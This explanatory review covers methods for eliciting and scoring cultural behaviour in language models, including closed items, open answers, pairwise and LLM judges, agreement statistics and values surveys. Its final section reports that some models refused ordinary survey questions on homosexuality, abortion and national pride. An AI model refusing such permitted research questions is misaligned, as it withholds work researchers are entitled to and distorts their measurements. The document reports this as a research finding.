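# Eliciting cultural behaviour from language models with closed items, open generation, pairwise judgments and error coding

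## What cultural behaviour is and four ways to elicit it

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce more text, and assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on one. People ask these assistants how to dress for a funeral, how to turn down a superior's invitation or what to cook for a festival. Cultural behaviour is what a model says or does in cases like these, where the right or expected response depends on a community's knowledge, values or norms.

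Researchers measure cultural behaviour with four main elicitation formats, which are ways of drawing a response from a model or a rater. They give the model a question with fixed answers (a closed item), let it write its own answer (open generation), have a person or another model choose between two texts (pairwise judgment), or have someone mark and categorise the faults in a text (error coding). The same model can look competent in one format and fail in another, so a score means little unless the reader knows how the researchers got it.

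### Knowledge, values and norms

The word "culture" covers different things in different tests. In *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) reviewed 90 papers published between 2020 and 2024 and found that none explicitly defined it. Instead, each paper's choice of test questions determined which aspect of culture it measured, such as food or moral attitudes.

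Factual knowledge of practices is the simplest thing such tests measure. In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) asked people in India which game goes with the harvest festival. People in South India answered Jallikattu, a bull-taming contest, and people in Central India answered kite flying. A question like this has a right answer where a community agrees on one.

Values are what people hold to be important or right in general. Surveys such as the World Values Survey collect answers from people in many countries to questions about family, religion, authority and trust. People in the same country disagree, so no single answer is correct, and a model's answers are compared with the distribution of human answers. Cultural alignment usually means how closely the two match.

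Norms of conduct concern what a person should do in a particular situation. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, September 2026) gives the example of laughing, which is appropriate at a party but not at a funeral. The paper uses ratings from more than 25,000 people in 90 societies, who judged 150 scenarios, each pairing an everyday behaviour with a situation. The pattern of differences between societies can change from one behaviour to the next, so one cannot simply infer a country's norms from its general values. In the same paper, GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all estimated the differences between societies at less than half their measured size.

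*Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) divides the field differently. It sorts 20 benchmarks (standard sets of test items) by whether they frame culture as knowledge, as preference, as something people enact in context, or as bias. Its "preference" category includes both values and norms, and groups a benchmark of etiquette stories with one of moral dilemmas. Values and norms are worth separating because questions about etiquette, unlike questions about values, usually have an expected act as their answer.

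A single custom can be the basis for all three kinds of question. According to published etiquette, people in Indonesia do not open a wrapped present as soon as they receive it. "Do Indonesians usually open presents in front of the giver?" is a question about a fact, and "How important is it to spare other people embarrassment?" is about a value. "A guest has just handed me a present; what should I do?" requires a response that fits the norm. A model could answer the factual question correctly and still give bad advice.

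### One norm in four formats

The rule about presents comes from Cultural Atlas' *Indonesian Culture*, an online guide to customs, and Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, turned it into a test item for their dataset CultureLens. As a closed item it runs roughly as follows:

> At a birthday party in Indonesia, a guest gives the host a wrapped present. What should the host do with it?
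>
> A. Put it aside and open it later.
>
> B. Open it straight away.

The key is A. A program compares the model's letter with the key, which costs almost nothing and works the same way for any number of countries. But a model that picks at random scores 50%, and option A states the custom, so the model only has to recognise it. Closed items can also be true/false questions or rating scales. For instance, Eriksson and colleagues asked models to estimate a society's average rating of a behaviour on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5.

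Open generation gives the model no answer options. A user might write: "I'm having a birthday party at my house in Bandung and a colleague has just handed me a wrapped present. What do I do with it?" Or a researcher might ask for a short story about a birthday party in Bandung without mentioning presents. If a present appears in the story, what the host does with it comes from the model rather than the prompt. Free text is harder to score, because a reply such as "Thank her warmly; you can open it now or save it for later" is neither the documented custom nor its opposite. Arif and colleagues label such replies "partially aligned", a category that also includes advice that omits the custom altogether.

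A pairwise judgment sets two replies to the host's question side by side:

> Reply 1: Take it with both hands, thank her, and put it with the other presents. Open it when the guests have gone.
>
> Reply 2: Open it right away, so she can see how pleased you are!

The rater says which reply is better. This requires no answer key, and a local rater (someone with lived experience of the culture) can draw on knowledge that no key contains. The result shows only which reply the rater preferred. Both replies might be acceptable, or neither, and the rater may have picked Reply 1 for its calmer tone.

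In error coding the rater reads a whole text and marks what is wrong with it. Here is a passage from an imagined story, with the marks in bold:

> Rina took the parcel from her aunt **with her left hand**, **tore off the paper at once** and held the scarf up for the whole room to see.

Beside each mark, the rater enters a category, such as "gift etiquette", and often a severity, such as "minor". The closed item would have caught the torn paper but missed the left hand, because nobody had thought to ask about it. According to the same guide, Indonesians give and accept presents with both hands or with the right. Error coding finds faults that nobody anticipated, but it requires a careful reader for every text.

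### Three readings of an unexpected answer

Suppose a model answers B, that the host should open the present straight away, and the answer key counts this as an error. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (Bagheri Nezhad, 2026) distinguishes three possible explanations for this answer and proposes combining formats to tell them apart.

The cause could be missing knowledge, meaning that the model does not hold the norm in any form the tests can detect. Without knowledge of the Indonesian norm, it guesses or falls back on the custom most common in its training text. Arif and colleagues found similar behaviour in three models, which recommended conduct typical of English-speaking countries when the prompt named no country.

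The answer could be plausible variation, meaning that it differs from the key but a real share of the community would accept it. Cultural Atlas gives its rule about opening presents for Indonesians in general, with no figure for how many follow it. It is easy to imagine a family in Jakarta whose friends call for the present to be opened on the spot. Some evidence suggests that people see more room for choice at home than abroad. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, asked participants in five countries whether a person in a given scenario should follow the local norm or a personal preference. Participants agreed with one another least when the scenario took place in their own country.

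B could also be a norm violation, a response that members of the community broadly judge to breach one of their norms. In that case B is bad advice, and a host who followed it would embarrass the guest.

The test records the same letter B in every case. More than one reading can be true at once, because they answer different questions. Missing knowledge is a claim about the model, while plausible variation and norm violation are claims about how Indonesians would take the answer. A model may recommend a breach because it lacks the norm, or because it has the norm but fails to apply it, which is unused knowledge. Researchers can find out which norms the model has by putting more questions to it, but they have to ask Indonesians whether the answer is a breach. The remedies also differ, since the answer key needs correcting if the answer turns out to be plausible variation.

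### What an LLM judge is

There are often too many free answers for people to mark. Madhusudan and colleagues put 1,630 questions about regional customs in India to eight models, thirty times each, and collected more than 390,000 answers. They used an LLM judge, which is a large language model (LLM) that scores, compares or annotates the output of models. Their judge, Gemini 3.0 Flash, gave one point to an answer that matched the reference, half a point to an answer that had the core of it but left out details or added extraneous ones, and nothing otherwise. It agreed with human annotators 87% to 88% of the time on a sample of 200 answers. The judge was also one of the eight models tested, but it did not obviously favour itself, since its own answers received the lowest share of full marks, 13.4%.

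For the gift item, Arif and colleagues used two judges, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-3.6-27B. Each received the country, the documented norm, the situation, the question and the model's reply, and returned "aligned", "partially aligned" or "misaligned". These labels measure whether the reply matches the documented norm, not whether an Indonesian guest would mind. If the norm is too strict for part of the population, the judge's marks will be too. Leaving the norm out does not solve the problem, because the judge must then rely on what it learned in training. Oh, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn in *Culture is Everywhere* that a judge brings its own cultural frame and may reinstate a dominant perspective, which makes the evaluation circular.

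### Agreement beyond chance

Researchers usually defend a judge, or a group of human raters, by reporting how often the raters agree. Raw agreement flatters them, because two people who label at random will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this in the case of two raters:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. The check that Arif and colleagues ran on their Gemma judge makes a convenient example. Three people labelled a sample of replies, producing 105 labels in all, and the percentages in the paper imply these counts:

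| | Judge: aligned | Judge: not aligned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: aligned | 49 | 13 | 62 |
| Person: not aligned | 2 | 41 | 43 |
| Total | 51 | 54 | 105 |

The person and the judge agree on 49 + 41 = 90 of the 105 labels, or 85.7%. Chance agreement is the agreement expected if each labelled independently at their own overall rate. Both would say "aligned" with probability 62/105 × 51/105 = 0.287 and "not aligned" with probability 43/105 × 54/105 = 0.211, which together give 0.497. Kappa is then (0.857 − 0.497) / (1 − 0.497) = 0.72, as the paper reports, so agreement is a little under three quarters of the way from chance to perfect. The table also shows that the judge was stricter than the person in 13 of the 15 disagreements, which kappa does not capture, so the judge's scores probably understate how many replies people would accept.

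With more than two raters, researchers can use Fleiss' kappa. The formula is the same, but observed agreement is the share of rater pairs that agree, averaged over the items, and chance agreement comes from the pooled labels of all raters. Suppose three Indonesians label four replies as "acceptable" or "breach". All three accept two of the replies and reject a third, and two of the three accept the last. All the rater pairs agree on the first three replies and one pair in three agrees on the last, so observed agreement is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1/3) / 4 = 0.833. Of the twelve labels, eight are "acceptable" and four are "breach", so chance agreement is (8/12)² + (4/12)² = 0.556. Fleiss' kappa is (0.833 − 0.556) / (1 − 0.556), or about 0.62.

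Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all the labels are the same. If two raters each reject 5 replies out of 100, with no overlap, they agree on 90% of the replies, but chance agreement is 90.5%, so kappa falls just below zero. Borah and colleagues, whose annotators agreed on 96.3% of their checks, therefore reported coefficients that tolerate lopsided labels. The meaning of an agreement figure also depends on what the raters were judging. Madhusudan and colleagues report a perfect Fleiss' kappa of 1.0 between two annotators, who were checking whether at least four of five participants from a region had given equivalent answers. This kappa measures the annotators' agreement on that check, not how widely people in the region share the custom.

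### Countries and languages as stand-ins

The gift item treats Indonesia as one culture, and most studies do something similar. Adilazuarda and colleagues surveyed 90 papers and found that 37 used a geographical region as a proxy for culture, 35 used a language, and 17 used both.

Convenience is not the only reason to use country as a proxy for culture. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016) point out in *Does Country Equate with Culture?* that schools, media and political institutions shape what people value and tend to follow national borders. But a country can serve as a proxy only if its residents resemble one another and differ from the residents of other countries. Taras and colleagues tested this by pooling 558 studies that used one well-known questionnaire framework for cultural values, and found that about 80% of the variation lay within countries.

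That result concerns values, but the Indian data of Madhusudan and colleagues show a similar pattern for everyday practices. Of the 132 questions on which people within each of five regions agreed on an answer, only 52 (39.4%) had the same answer in all five. The exact percentage deserves little weight because the sample had only five people per region, but a test with one "Indian" answer per question would have marked many Indians wrong about their own customs. Customs also differ between groups in the Indonesian guide. Chinese Indonesians may decline a present two or three times before accepting it, so a model that described this as the Indonesian custom would be wrong about most hosts.

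Language is not a reliable stand-in for culture either. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual test of regional knowledge, found that asking in Spanish instead of English can help models more with some Spanish-speaking countries than with others, which a single score for Spanish would hide. Eriksson and colleagues compared Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where respondents had filled in the same Arabic questionnaire but rated everyday behaviour differently. None of the four models they tested reproduced this difference, whether asked in English or Arabic.

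## Closed questions about cultural knowledge

The correct answer to the Indonesian gift item came from a published guide, but few guides record what children in Azerbaijan eat between meals or when people in Ecuador have dinner. Researchers who want to test such everyday knowledge have to collect it themselves. They also need wrong options that a model cannot easily rule out, and how they find those options affects how strongly a high score indicates cultural knowledge.

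### Where questions, keys and wrong options come from

Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *BLEND*, asked native speakers from 16 countries and regions to write questions about food, sport, family, education, holidays and work. They dropped questions that made sense in only one country and turned the rest into 500 templates that they could use for every country, such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?" Usually five people from each place then answered each question in their own words, giving up to three answers each. Reviewers merged answers that meant the same thing and counted how many people gave each one.

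In the multiple-choice version of BLEnD, the correct answer is the one with the most votes. The three wrong options are answers that people elsewhere gave to the same question, each from a different country. Every option is therefore a real custom somewhere, and a model has to pick the one that belongs to the country in the question. This method saves work because nobody has to invent wrong answers. Its weakness is that customs overlap, so a snack that Greeks named first may be common in Spain as well.

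*SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) extended BLEnD to 33 language-culture pairs and opened it to outside teams as part of SemEval, a yearly series of competitions for language software. This time, native speakers read the finished multiple-choice items and flagged any with a second correct option.

In the multiple-choice track, the best team averaged 94.81% on the newly collected datasets. Its system ran GPT-5-mini on each question, took majority votes across regions and had three models debate the answers still in doubt. GPT-4.1 with a plain instruction averaged 92.69%. The other track used open generation, with systems writing short answers. The best team in that track gave GPT-5.2 a searchable store of cultural documents and averaged 59.5%, level with plain GPT-4.1. The best teams' averages differ by about 35 points, but the comparison is only approximate because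 the two averages cover different sets of regions.

Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) built *CulturalBench* from customs that contributors knew from their own lives, rather than from templates. One contributor, for example, described how Singaporeans reserve seats with a packet of tissues. An AI helper turned each description into a question with four options, and the contributor tested it on a model and revised it to make it harder. Five people from the country then checked each question and ticked every option they thought was right. The team kept a question only if at least four of the five agreed on an option, which cut more than 3,000 questions to 1,696, covering 45 countries and regions.

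CulturalBench has two versions. The Easy version has ordinary four-option questions. In the Hard version, each option becomes a separate true/false question, and a model gets credit only if it judges all four correctly. The best of the 29 models that Chiu and colleagues tested, OpenAI's o1 from 2024, scored 89.6% on Easy and 61.5% on Hard, compared with a human score of 92.4% on both. These figures are too old to show how current models perform.

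### What a guesser would score

With four options, random guessing scores 25%. On CulturalBench-Hard, a model that guesses true or false at random for each of the four statements gets all four right with probability 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. Chiu and colleagues use this as their baseline.

A slightly cleverer guesser does better. Most of the questions (1,554 of the 1,696) have exactly one true option, so it pays to answer "true" a quarter of the time instead of half. To score, the guesser must say "true" to the right option and "false" to the other three:

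0.25 × 0.75³ = 0.105

If a question has one true option out of four, a guesser who independently marks each option true with probability q gets all four right with probability q(1 − q)³. This is highest when q is 1/4, at about 10.5%. On a question with two true options, the same guesser with q at 1/4 succeeds 3.5% of the time, so its average over the whole test is about 10%.

The correction for chance in Cohen's kappa can also be used here to calculate the share of questions that a model knows, assuming it guesses blindly on the rest. For o1 that share is 86% on Easy and 57% on Hard. The correction widens the gap between the versions from 28 points to 29, so blind luck does not explain why o1 did so much better on Easy.

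Informed guessing might explain some of it. Chiu and colleagues converted each country's name and each option into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with related meanings close together. They then picked the option closest to the country's name, without using the question, and scored 40.4% on Easy. The same method may work on BLEnD, since its wrong options come from other countries. But o1 still scores 83% on Easy when corrected for chance using 40.4% instead of 25% as the chance level.

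Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the Hard format. When a model sees four options together, it only has to pick the best one. The Hard version presents each option as a separate statement, so the model has to decide how common a custom must be before people "usually" follow it, and it has to judge all four statements correctly. If its errors were independent, o1 judged about 89% of the single statements correctly, since 0.89⁴ is roughly 0.62. The human checkers saw all four options together, so if the human score of 92.4% comes from them, as seems likely, it is not directly comparable with scores on the Hard version.

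Hew, Low and colleagues (2025), in *MyCulture*, tried to reduce guessing by removing the preset answers. Their test of Malaysian culture, written in Malay, has 1,326 questions in each of two forms. One question lists four statements about traditional food, one of which falsely says that satay comes from Thailand. In the ordinary multiple-choice form, the model picks one of four preset combinations of statements. Two of the combinations include the satay statement, so a model that knows only that this statement is false can rule them out and has an even chance of guessing correctly between the other two. In the other form, the model has to select all the true statements itself.

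Hew and colleagues show how much harder guessing becomes with the example of choosing 4 correct items from 8. There are 70 possible sets, so picking the right one takes log₂(70), or about 6.1 bits, where one bit halves the number of possibilities. Picking one of four options takes 2 bits. Their actual questions are easier to guess than the example. Each has four statements, one or more of which may be true, giving 15 possible sets. Picking the right set takes 3.9 bits, and a guesser is right 6.7% of the time.

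For questions that ask the model to match four items with four others, the paper gives a chance level of 0.17%. This is too low for a guesser who notices that each item has exactly one partner, because there are then only 24 ways to match all four, and the chance level is 4.2%.

All 14 models scored at least 17 points lower without the preset answers. GPT-4o, the best model, fell from 67.87% to 38.39%. After correction for chance, its scores are about 57% and 35%, so most of the drop remains. Part of the drop must come from having no options to eliminate, and part from the scoring, which gives no credit to a model that finds two of three true statements. Adding bits to a question makes a lucky guess less likely without making the question a better measure of culture. *MSQA* (2026) drops options altogether and asks for a short answer with only one verifiable form.

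### Complaints that better items would meet

Oh and colleagues criticise the usual approach as a "trivia-centered paradigm" that reduces culture to isolated facts with one right answer. Several complaints about this approach concern how the items are written, and a more careful writer could address them without giving up fixed answers.

In *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026) object that BLEnD's questions require generalisations, such as what young people in Spain usually drink at a night club. People differ in how they see such things, and their answers tend towards what a tourist would notice.

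An answer key based on residents' own answers can expose clichés in a model's responses. In 2024, Myung and colleagues had people examine GPT-4's wrong short answers. These reviewers classed 48% of the wrong answers about Ethiopia as stereotypes, and for West Java the model kept answering questions about food with seblak, a famous local dish. The multiple-choice version is worse at exposing local clichés because its wrong options come from other countries and so will rarely include one like seblak.

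Branco and colleagues also object to encyclopedic questions, because the answers are widely available on the web and often have little to do with what people regard as their culture. They wrote 327 questions in European Portuguese under stricter rules. Each question has a single factual answer that anyone who grew up in Portugal should know, is phrased as in casual conversation, and doesn't name the country, for instance "Who was the first king?" For comparison, they prepared 232 questions in the style of BLEnD. The models wrote short answers to both sets.

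Gemini 2.5 Flash got 35.78% of the new questions right, and 77.68% when instructed to assume a Portuguese context. The same instruction made almost no difference on the BLEnD-style questions (55.17% without it and 54.74% with it), presumably because most of them already name the country. So Gemini had the knowledge to answer many of the questions it first got wrong, but did not assume a Portuguese context until instructed to.

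Gervásio 70B, a version of Llama 70B with extra training in Portuguese, led Llama by 14 points on the plain questions but trailed it by 2 when both had the instruction. The extra training seems to have changed the model's default country more than its knowledge of Portugal. That default matters because users rarely say where they live, but it should be scored separately from knowledge.

The remedy has its own problems. The rules require questions that ChatGPT and similar models get wrong, so low scores partly reflect how the questions were selected. A question about the first king is also closer to trivia than one about what people drink on a night out.

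A more serious issue is whose answers the key reflects. Wu and colleagues (2025) audited 105 benchmarks of cultural alignment. According to Bagheri Nezhad's summary, these tests concentrate on majority populations, dominant languages and national categories, and cover minorities and subcultures much less. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the audit's figure for majority focus as 97.1%.

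A benchmark's coverage can also be narrower than it appears. In *Whose Facts Count?*, Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026) found that a single contributor's questions about founding dates in Colombia made up 2.70% (about 117) of the 4,326 short factual questions in OpenAI's SimpleQA. These questions inflated the benchmark's apparent coverage of the Global South.

According to AlKhamissi and colleagues, a common fault of these tests is that a handful of annotators stand in for a whole group. If 60% of a country follows custom A and 40% follows custom B, and five randomly chosen people each name their own custom, B wins the vote 32% of the time. The answer key then contradicts what most people do. Under a four-out-of-five rule like CulturalBench's, 58% of such questions would be dropped, and a fifth of the remaining questions would still have B as the answer. A strict rule therefore removes many of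 the customs on which people differ and still leaves some wrong answers in the key. Asking more people, from more parts of the country, would help with both problems without changing the format.

### Complaints about fixed answers as such

Other objections apply however well the items are written. Oh and colleagues point out that in Korea a professional email to a superior often begins with a remark about the season or the weather. A closed item can test whether a model recognises this custom, but not whether it would follow the custom when a user simply asks for a draft.

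Closed questions also miss errors of tone, because a model that answers only with a letter from A to D cannot make them. For example, Oh and colleagues describe a reply in Korean that opens with an informal "Good question!", which is grammatical but awkward because English speakers talk like that and Koreans generally do not.

AlKhamissi and colleagues also criticise test questions for leaving out context, but the format is only partly responsible. A question can describe who is present and what has just happened, as the gift item does. However, the writer then decides which details matter, and noticing the relevant detail is often the hard part of behaving well.

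Questions with several correct answers fall in between. In BLEnD, the most popular answer to a question received 3.16 of five votes on average, so typically about two people in five had not given it. Oh and colleagues argue that accuracy scores penalise valid variation in such cases. A closed test can partly allow for this by accepting more than one answer, as CulturalBench does where its checkers did. For example, it accepts both chopsticks and a spoon as utensils Chinese people usually use.

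In the 2024 study by Chiu and colleagues, models averaged 20.9% on the Hard versions of questions with several right answers and 49.6% on those with only one. Human scores on the two types differed by only 6.1 points. Chiu and colleagues conclude that the models settled too readily on the single most typical answer, a weakness that could be detected with a closed test.

True/false marks cannot show degrees of agreement. An option that three of the five checkers accepted counts as false, just like one that nobody accepted. Researchers can weight answers by the share of people who give them, but a model still cannot give a good answer that is not on the list.

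A wrong answer to a multiple-choice question also doesn't show why the model chose it. Question writers can reduce this problem by making each wrong option match a particular mistake. BLEnD does this to a small extent by accident, since a wrong choice shows which other country's custom the model picked.

### What closed items do well

Even Oh and colleagues grant that existing benchmarks are useful for comparing models, which is the main reason to keep them. The SemEval competition drew more than 880 submissions across its two tracks. Every multiple-choice system answered the same questions and was scored by the same rule, with no judgement by a person or another model. Short answers are harder to score consistently. When one team had people re-mark its system's Persian answers, the score was 18 points higher than the official program's, which had missed many correct word forms. Multiple-choice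 results are not perfectly stable either, since another team found that a model's choice could depend on the order of the options.

Closed items also make a human baseline easy to collect, because people and models can answer the same questions and be scored the same way. The human baseline of 92.4% on CulturalBench shows that its questions are answerable and that 100% is not a sensible target. However, it is not an estimate of how well an average resident would do on a random question about local customs, because the four-out-of-five rule had already removed the questions on which residents disagreed.

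In 2024, multiple choice also seemed to be a fair substitute for short answers, which are more laborious. Myung and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 between the models' average scores for each country on multiple choice and on short answers in English, so both formats put the countries in nearly the same order.

The 2026 results give less reason for confidence, because multiple-choice scores are now close to the maximum. GPT-4.1 scored 99.23% on multiple-choice questions about Bulgaria and 90.25% on those about Australia, but on short-answer questions in English it scored 57% for Bulgaria and 72% for Australia. The multiple-choice score for Australia may be lower because Australian customs resemble those of other countries in the pool, which makes the wrong options harder to reject.

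Repeated use makes a fixed test less useful in another way. BLEnD has been public since 2024, and some SemEval entries achieved perfect or near-perfect scores on parts of the original data. Ousidhoum and colleagues suspected that newer models had trained on that data, so they based their main results on the newly collected datasets. Keeping a closed test useful therefore requires collecting new questions and answers from local people.

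## Closed questions about values

Survey organisations have already collected local answers to questions about values, whereas tests of customs lack such answers. The latest wave of the World Values Survey covers 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 respondents in each and more than 50 translations, according to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025). Researchers can ask a model the same questions, but because there are no correct answers, they can only measure how much its replies differ from those of a particular population.

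### From a questionnaire to a distance

Besides the World Values Survey, researchers often use two sets of questions. Hofstede's questionnaire, the Values Survey Module, has 24 questions and scores each country on six dimensions, such as individualism and uncertainty avoidance. GlobalOpinionQA combines questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation.

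Survey questions need little adaptation. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) compares 59 countries using 160 questions that the World Values Survey asked in all of them, and gives models the same answer options that people had. For "How important is family in your life?", these run from "Very important" to "Not at all important". Some researchers ask each question once, but *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) repeats questions from the European Social Survey 20 times with each model, which shows how much a model's answers vary.

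To compare answers across questions, researchers usually convert them to a scale from 0 to 1:

converted answer = (answer − lowest option) / (highest option − lowest option)

If a model answers "Rather important", the second of four options, its answer becomes 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. If one country averages 0.10 on that question and another 0.40, the model is 0.23 from the first and 0.07 from the second. Researchers combine these differences over all the questions and call the model more aligned with the country at the smaller distance, which does not mean that its answers are better.

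Comparing average answers can mislead. If half of a country chooses 1 on a five-point scale and half chooses 5, a model that always answers 3 matches the average, although nobody gave that answer. Comparing whole distributions solves this problem but still treats each question separately. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) therefore also examines whether a model's answers to different questions correlate as people's do.

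Many studies reduce a model's answers to a point on the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map. One axis runs from survival to self-expression values, and the other from traditional to secular values. Researchers take each country's average answers to ten questions, find the two combinations of questions along which countries differ most, and use the same combinations to place the model on the map.

On such measures, models' answers tend to be close to those of a few rich countries. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, put 63 questions from Hofstede's questionnaire and the World Values Survey to ten models in 11 languages. The models leaned towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan, regardless of where the models came from. Asking a model to take a country's perspective brought its answers closer to that country's than switching to the local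 language did. Doing both worked no better than asking for that perspective in English.

The models also gave fairly neutral answers on most topics, which makes the distances harder to interpret. A model that answers near the middle of every scale will seem close to any country whose averages are near the middle, even if opinion there is sharply divided.

### Reversing the options

A distance is informative only if it survives trivial changes to the questionnaire. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. All five are now old, so the results do not describe current models.

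One study used 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA with data for 15 countries. One test reversed the scale, so that 1 meant "Not at all important" instead of "Very important". Another changed the answer labels, so that the model replied with a bare number or with the full text of the option. Both changes significantly shifted every model's answers, although neither affects the meaning of the question. The shifts were often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries on the 0-to-1 scale.

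One step on a four-option question is 0.33, so a model reaches the 0.114 threshold by moving only one step in the same direction on about a third of the questions. National averages are so close together that a small format effect can change which country a model seems to resemble. People also respond to the order of options, but Khan and colleagues did not compare the models' shifts with those people show when a questionnaire is reversed.

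*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work on the causes. In a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues, LLaMA-30B chose A on 34.6% of a balanced set of four-option questions and D on 15.8%, and the letters themselves mattered more than their position. Meyer and colleagues gave 29 psychological questionnaires to 56 models and found that models that agreed more with one kind of statement, such as "I am talkative", also tended to agree more with its opposite, such as "I am quiet" (correlations of 0.61 to 0.81). Among people, these correlations are negative (−0.69 to −0.82). On a values survey, a model with this tendency would resemble whichever countries happen to agree with the statements as worded.

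### Cover letters and borrowed perspectives

Khan and colleagues also looked for values that models show in their decisions but do not state. They had GPT-4o rewrite job applicants' cover letters in pairs with opposite tones, such as individualist and collectivist, with 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. In the comparative version of the test, each of the five models saw both letters and rated how strongly it preferred one. In the absolute version, it separately rated how likely it was to select each candidate.

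Comparative and absolute ratings gave significantly different average preferences on three of the six dimensions. The comparative ratings were more spread out, while the absolute ratings clustered around no preference. Some of that difference is expected, since a recruiter who slightly prefers one of two good letters can say so in a comparison but may give both the same mark when rating them separately.

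Other changes mattered more. When models had to explain themselves before rating, their preferences between long-term and short-term orientation shifted by 0.770 on a scale from −1 to 1. Casting the model as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach had effects of up to 0.367, while using four, five or six rating points had effects of at most 0.088. It is unclear whether the ratings measured cultural values, because rewriting a letter in a "restrained" tone may simply make it a weaker application.

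In a third experiment, each model answered Hofstede's questionnaire on behalf of 13 countries. Khan and colleagues grouped the countries by all six dimensions and then by fewer. Groups based on very few dimensions matched the six-dimension groups little better than chance. The same was true of real national data, so the result is a reason not to judge any culture or model by one or two dimensions.

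They also prompted the models to answer as people from each of the 15 countries. The average distance between models and people was then 6.14 times the distance between people in different countries. A prompt optimised by a program using examples of human answers reduced this ratio to 1.94, so on average another country's population was still a better stand-in than the model.

If the human figures are national averages, as seems likely, the method probably exaggerates the gap between model and human answers. A country can average 0.5 on a four-option question, but a model that picks one option will be at least 0.17 away from that average, which is more than the standard deviation between countries.

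### A ranking that depends on the missing option

The last experiment re-examined a widely discussed result from *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues. The paper reported that GPT-4o valued lives in the United States less than lives in China, and lives in China less than lives in Pakistan. Its method presents two outcomes and requires the model to answer "A" or "B".

Khan and colleagues suspected that this requirement was creating the preferences. They had GPT-4o compare lives in 11 countries, running every pair in both directions three times. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose "no preference" for every country pair. On a four-point scale without the midpoint, it favoured some countries over others, much as in the original study. They concluded that such answers result largely from how the question is put and should not be read as deep-seated bias.

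Mazeika and colleagues kept the forced choice in the version of their paper presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, and their method does offer a partial defence. They ask about each pair 20 times, ten times in each order, and fit a model in which every outcome has an average utility μ and a spread σ:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ converts the difference into a probability, and a difference of zero gives 50%. A model that has no preference and always answers "A" picks each outcome half the time when both orders are included, so the two outcomes get equal utilities. The fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's preferences on pairs not used in the fitting, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. Those figures come from 500 very different outcomes, including a coffee mug and $5,000, so they do not show that GPT-4o's preferences between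 nationalities are equally coherent.

Averaging over both orders addresses the concern that position produced the ranking, but not the neutral-option result, because Khan and colleagues also asked in both directions. The two findings are compatible. GPT-4o treated lives as equal when it could choose that option and leaned towards some countries when it could not. The forced choice is informative about tasks in which a model must pick one person, but it is weak evidence that the model would reject equality if that were an option. More generally, an evaluation without a neutral option cannot distinguish a firm preference from a slight lean unless it also measures the strength of the preference. Kabir and colleagues, whose work Didenko and colleagues also review, found stronger cultural alignment effects when models did not have to choose from fixed options.

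### Noise and signal on the cultural map

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured how much of a model's apparent position is noise. They put the ten questions behind the cultural map to 12 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several small open models. For each model and question, they calculated:

noise-to-signal ratio = (spread over repeats + spread over rewordings) / spread between models

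The repeats used one fixed prompt. The rewordings were 30 versions of the instructions, in neutral, friendly and combative tones, with the survey question unchanged. A ratio above 1 means the noise exceeds the differences between models.

The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 model-question pairs, or 42%. The other three of the 120 possible pairs had no ratio because the models refused to answer. GPT-4o's ratio was above 1 on six of the ten questions and GPT-4o-mini's on only two, so the larger model was not more reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratio was above 1 on one question, but its ratios are lower bounds because its repeats ran at settings that allowed no random variation.

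Changing only the tone of the instructions moved Mistral-7B by 2.41 units on the map, a distance comparable to that between countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.11. A question can also have a low median ratio even if one model answers it inconsistently. The question of whether homosexuality is justifiable had a low median ratio of 0.57, partly because four models consistently gave the maximum answer of 10, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer from its first under 25 of 29 other versions of the instructions.

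Refusals cause a separate problem. Llama-3.1-8B refused the questions about homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT-7B, a model built for Arabic, refused the one about national pride, so neither could be placed on the map. Nguyen and Ahmad had earlier tried to avoid a refusal by asking about "the role of God" instead of how important God is. The question's median ratio was 1.45 with that wording and 0.95 with the original. They advise keeping the survey's own words and reporting refusals separately, because a refusal counted as zero variation would look perfectly reliable.

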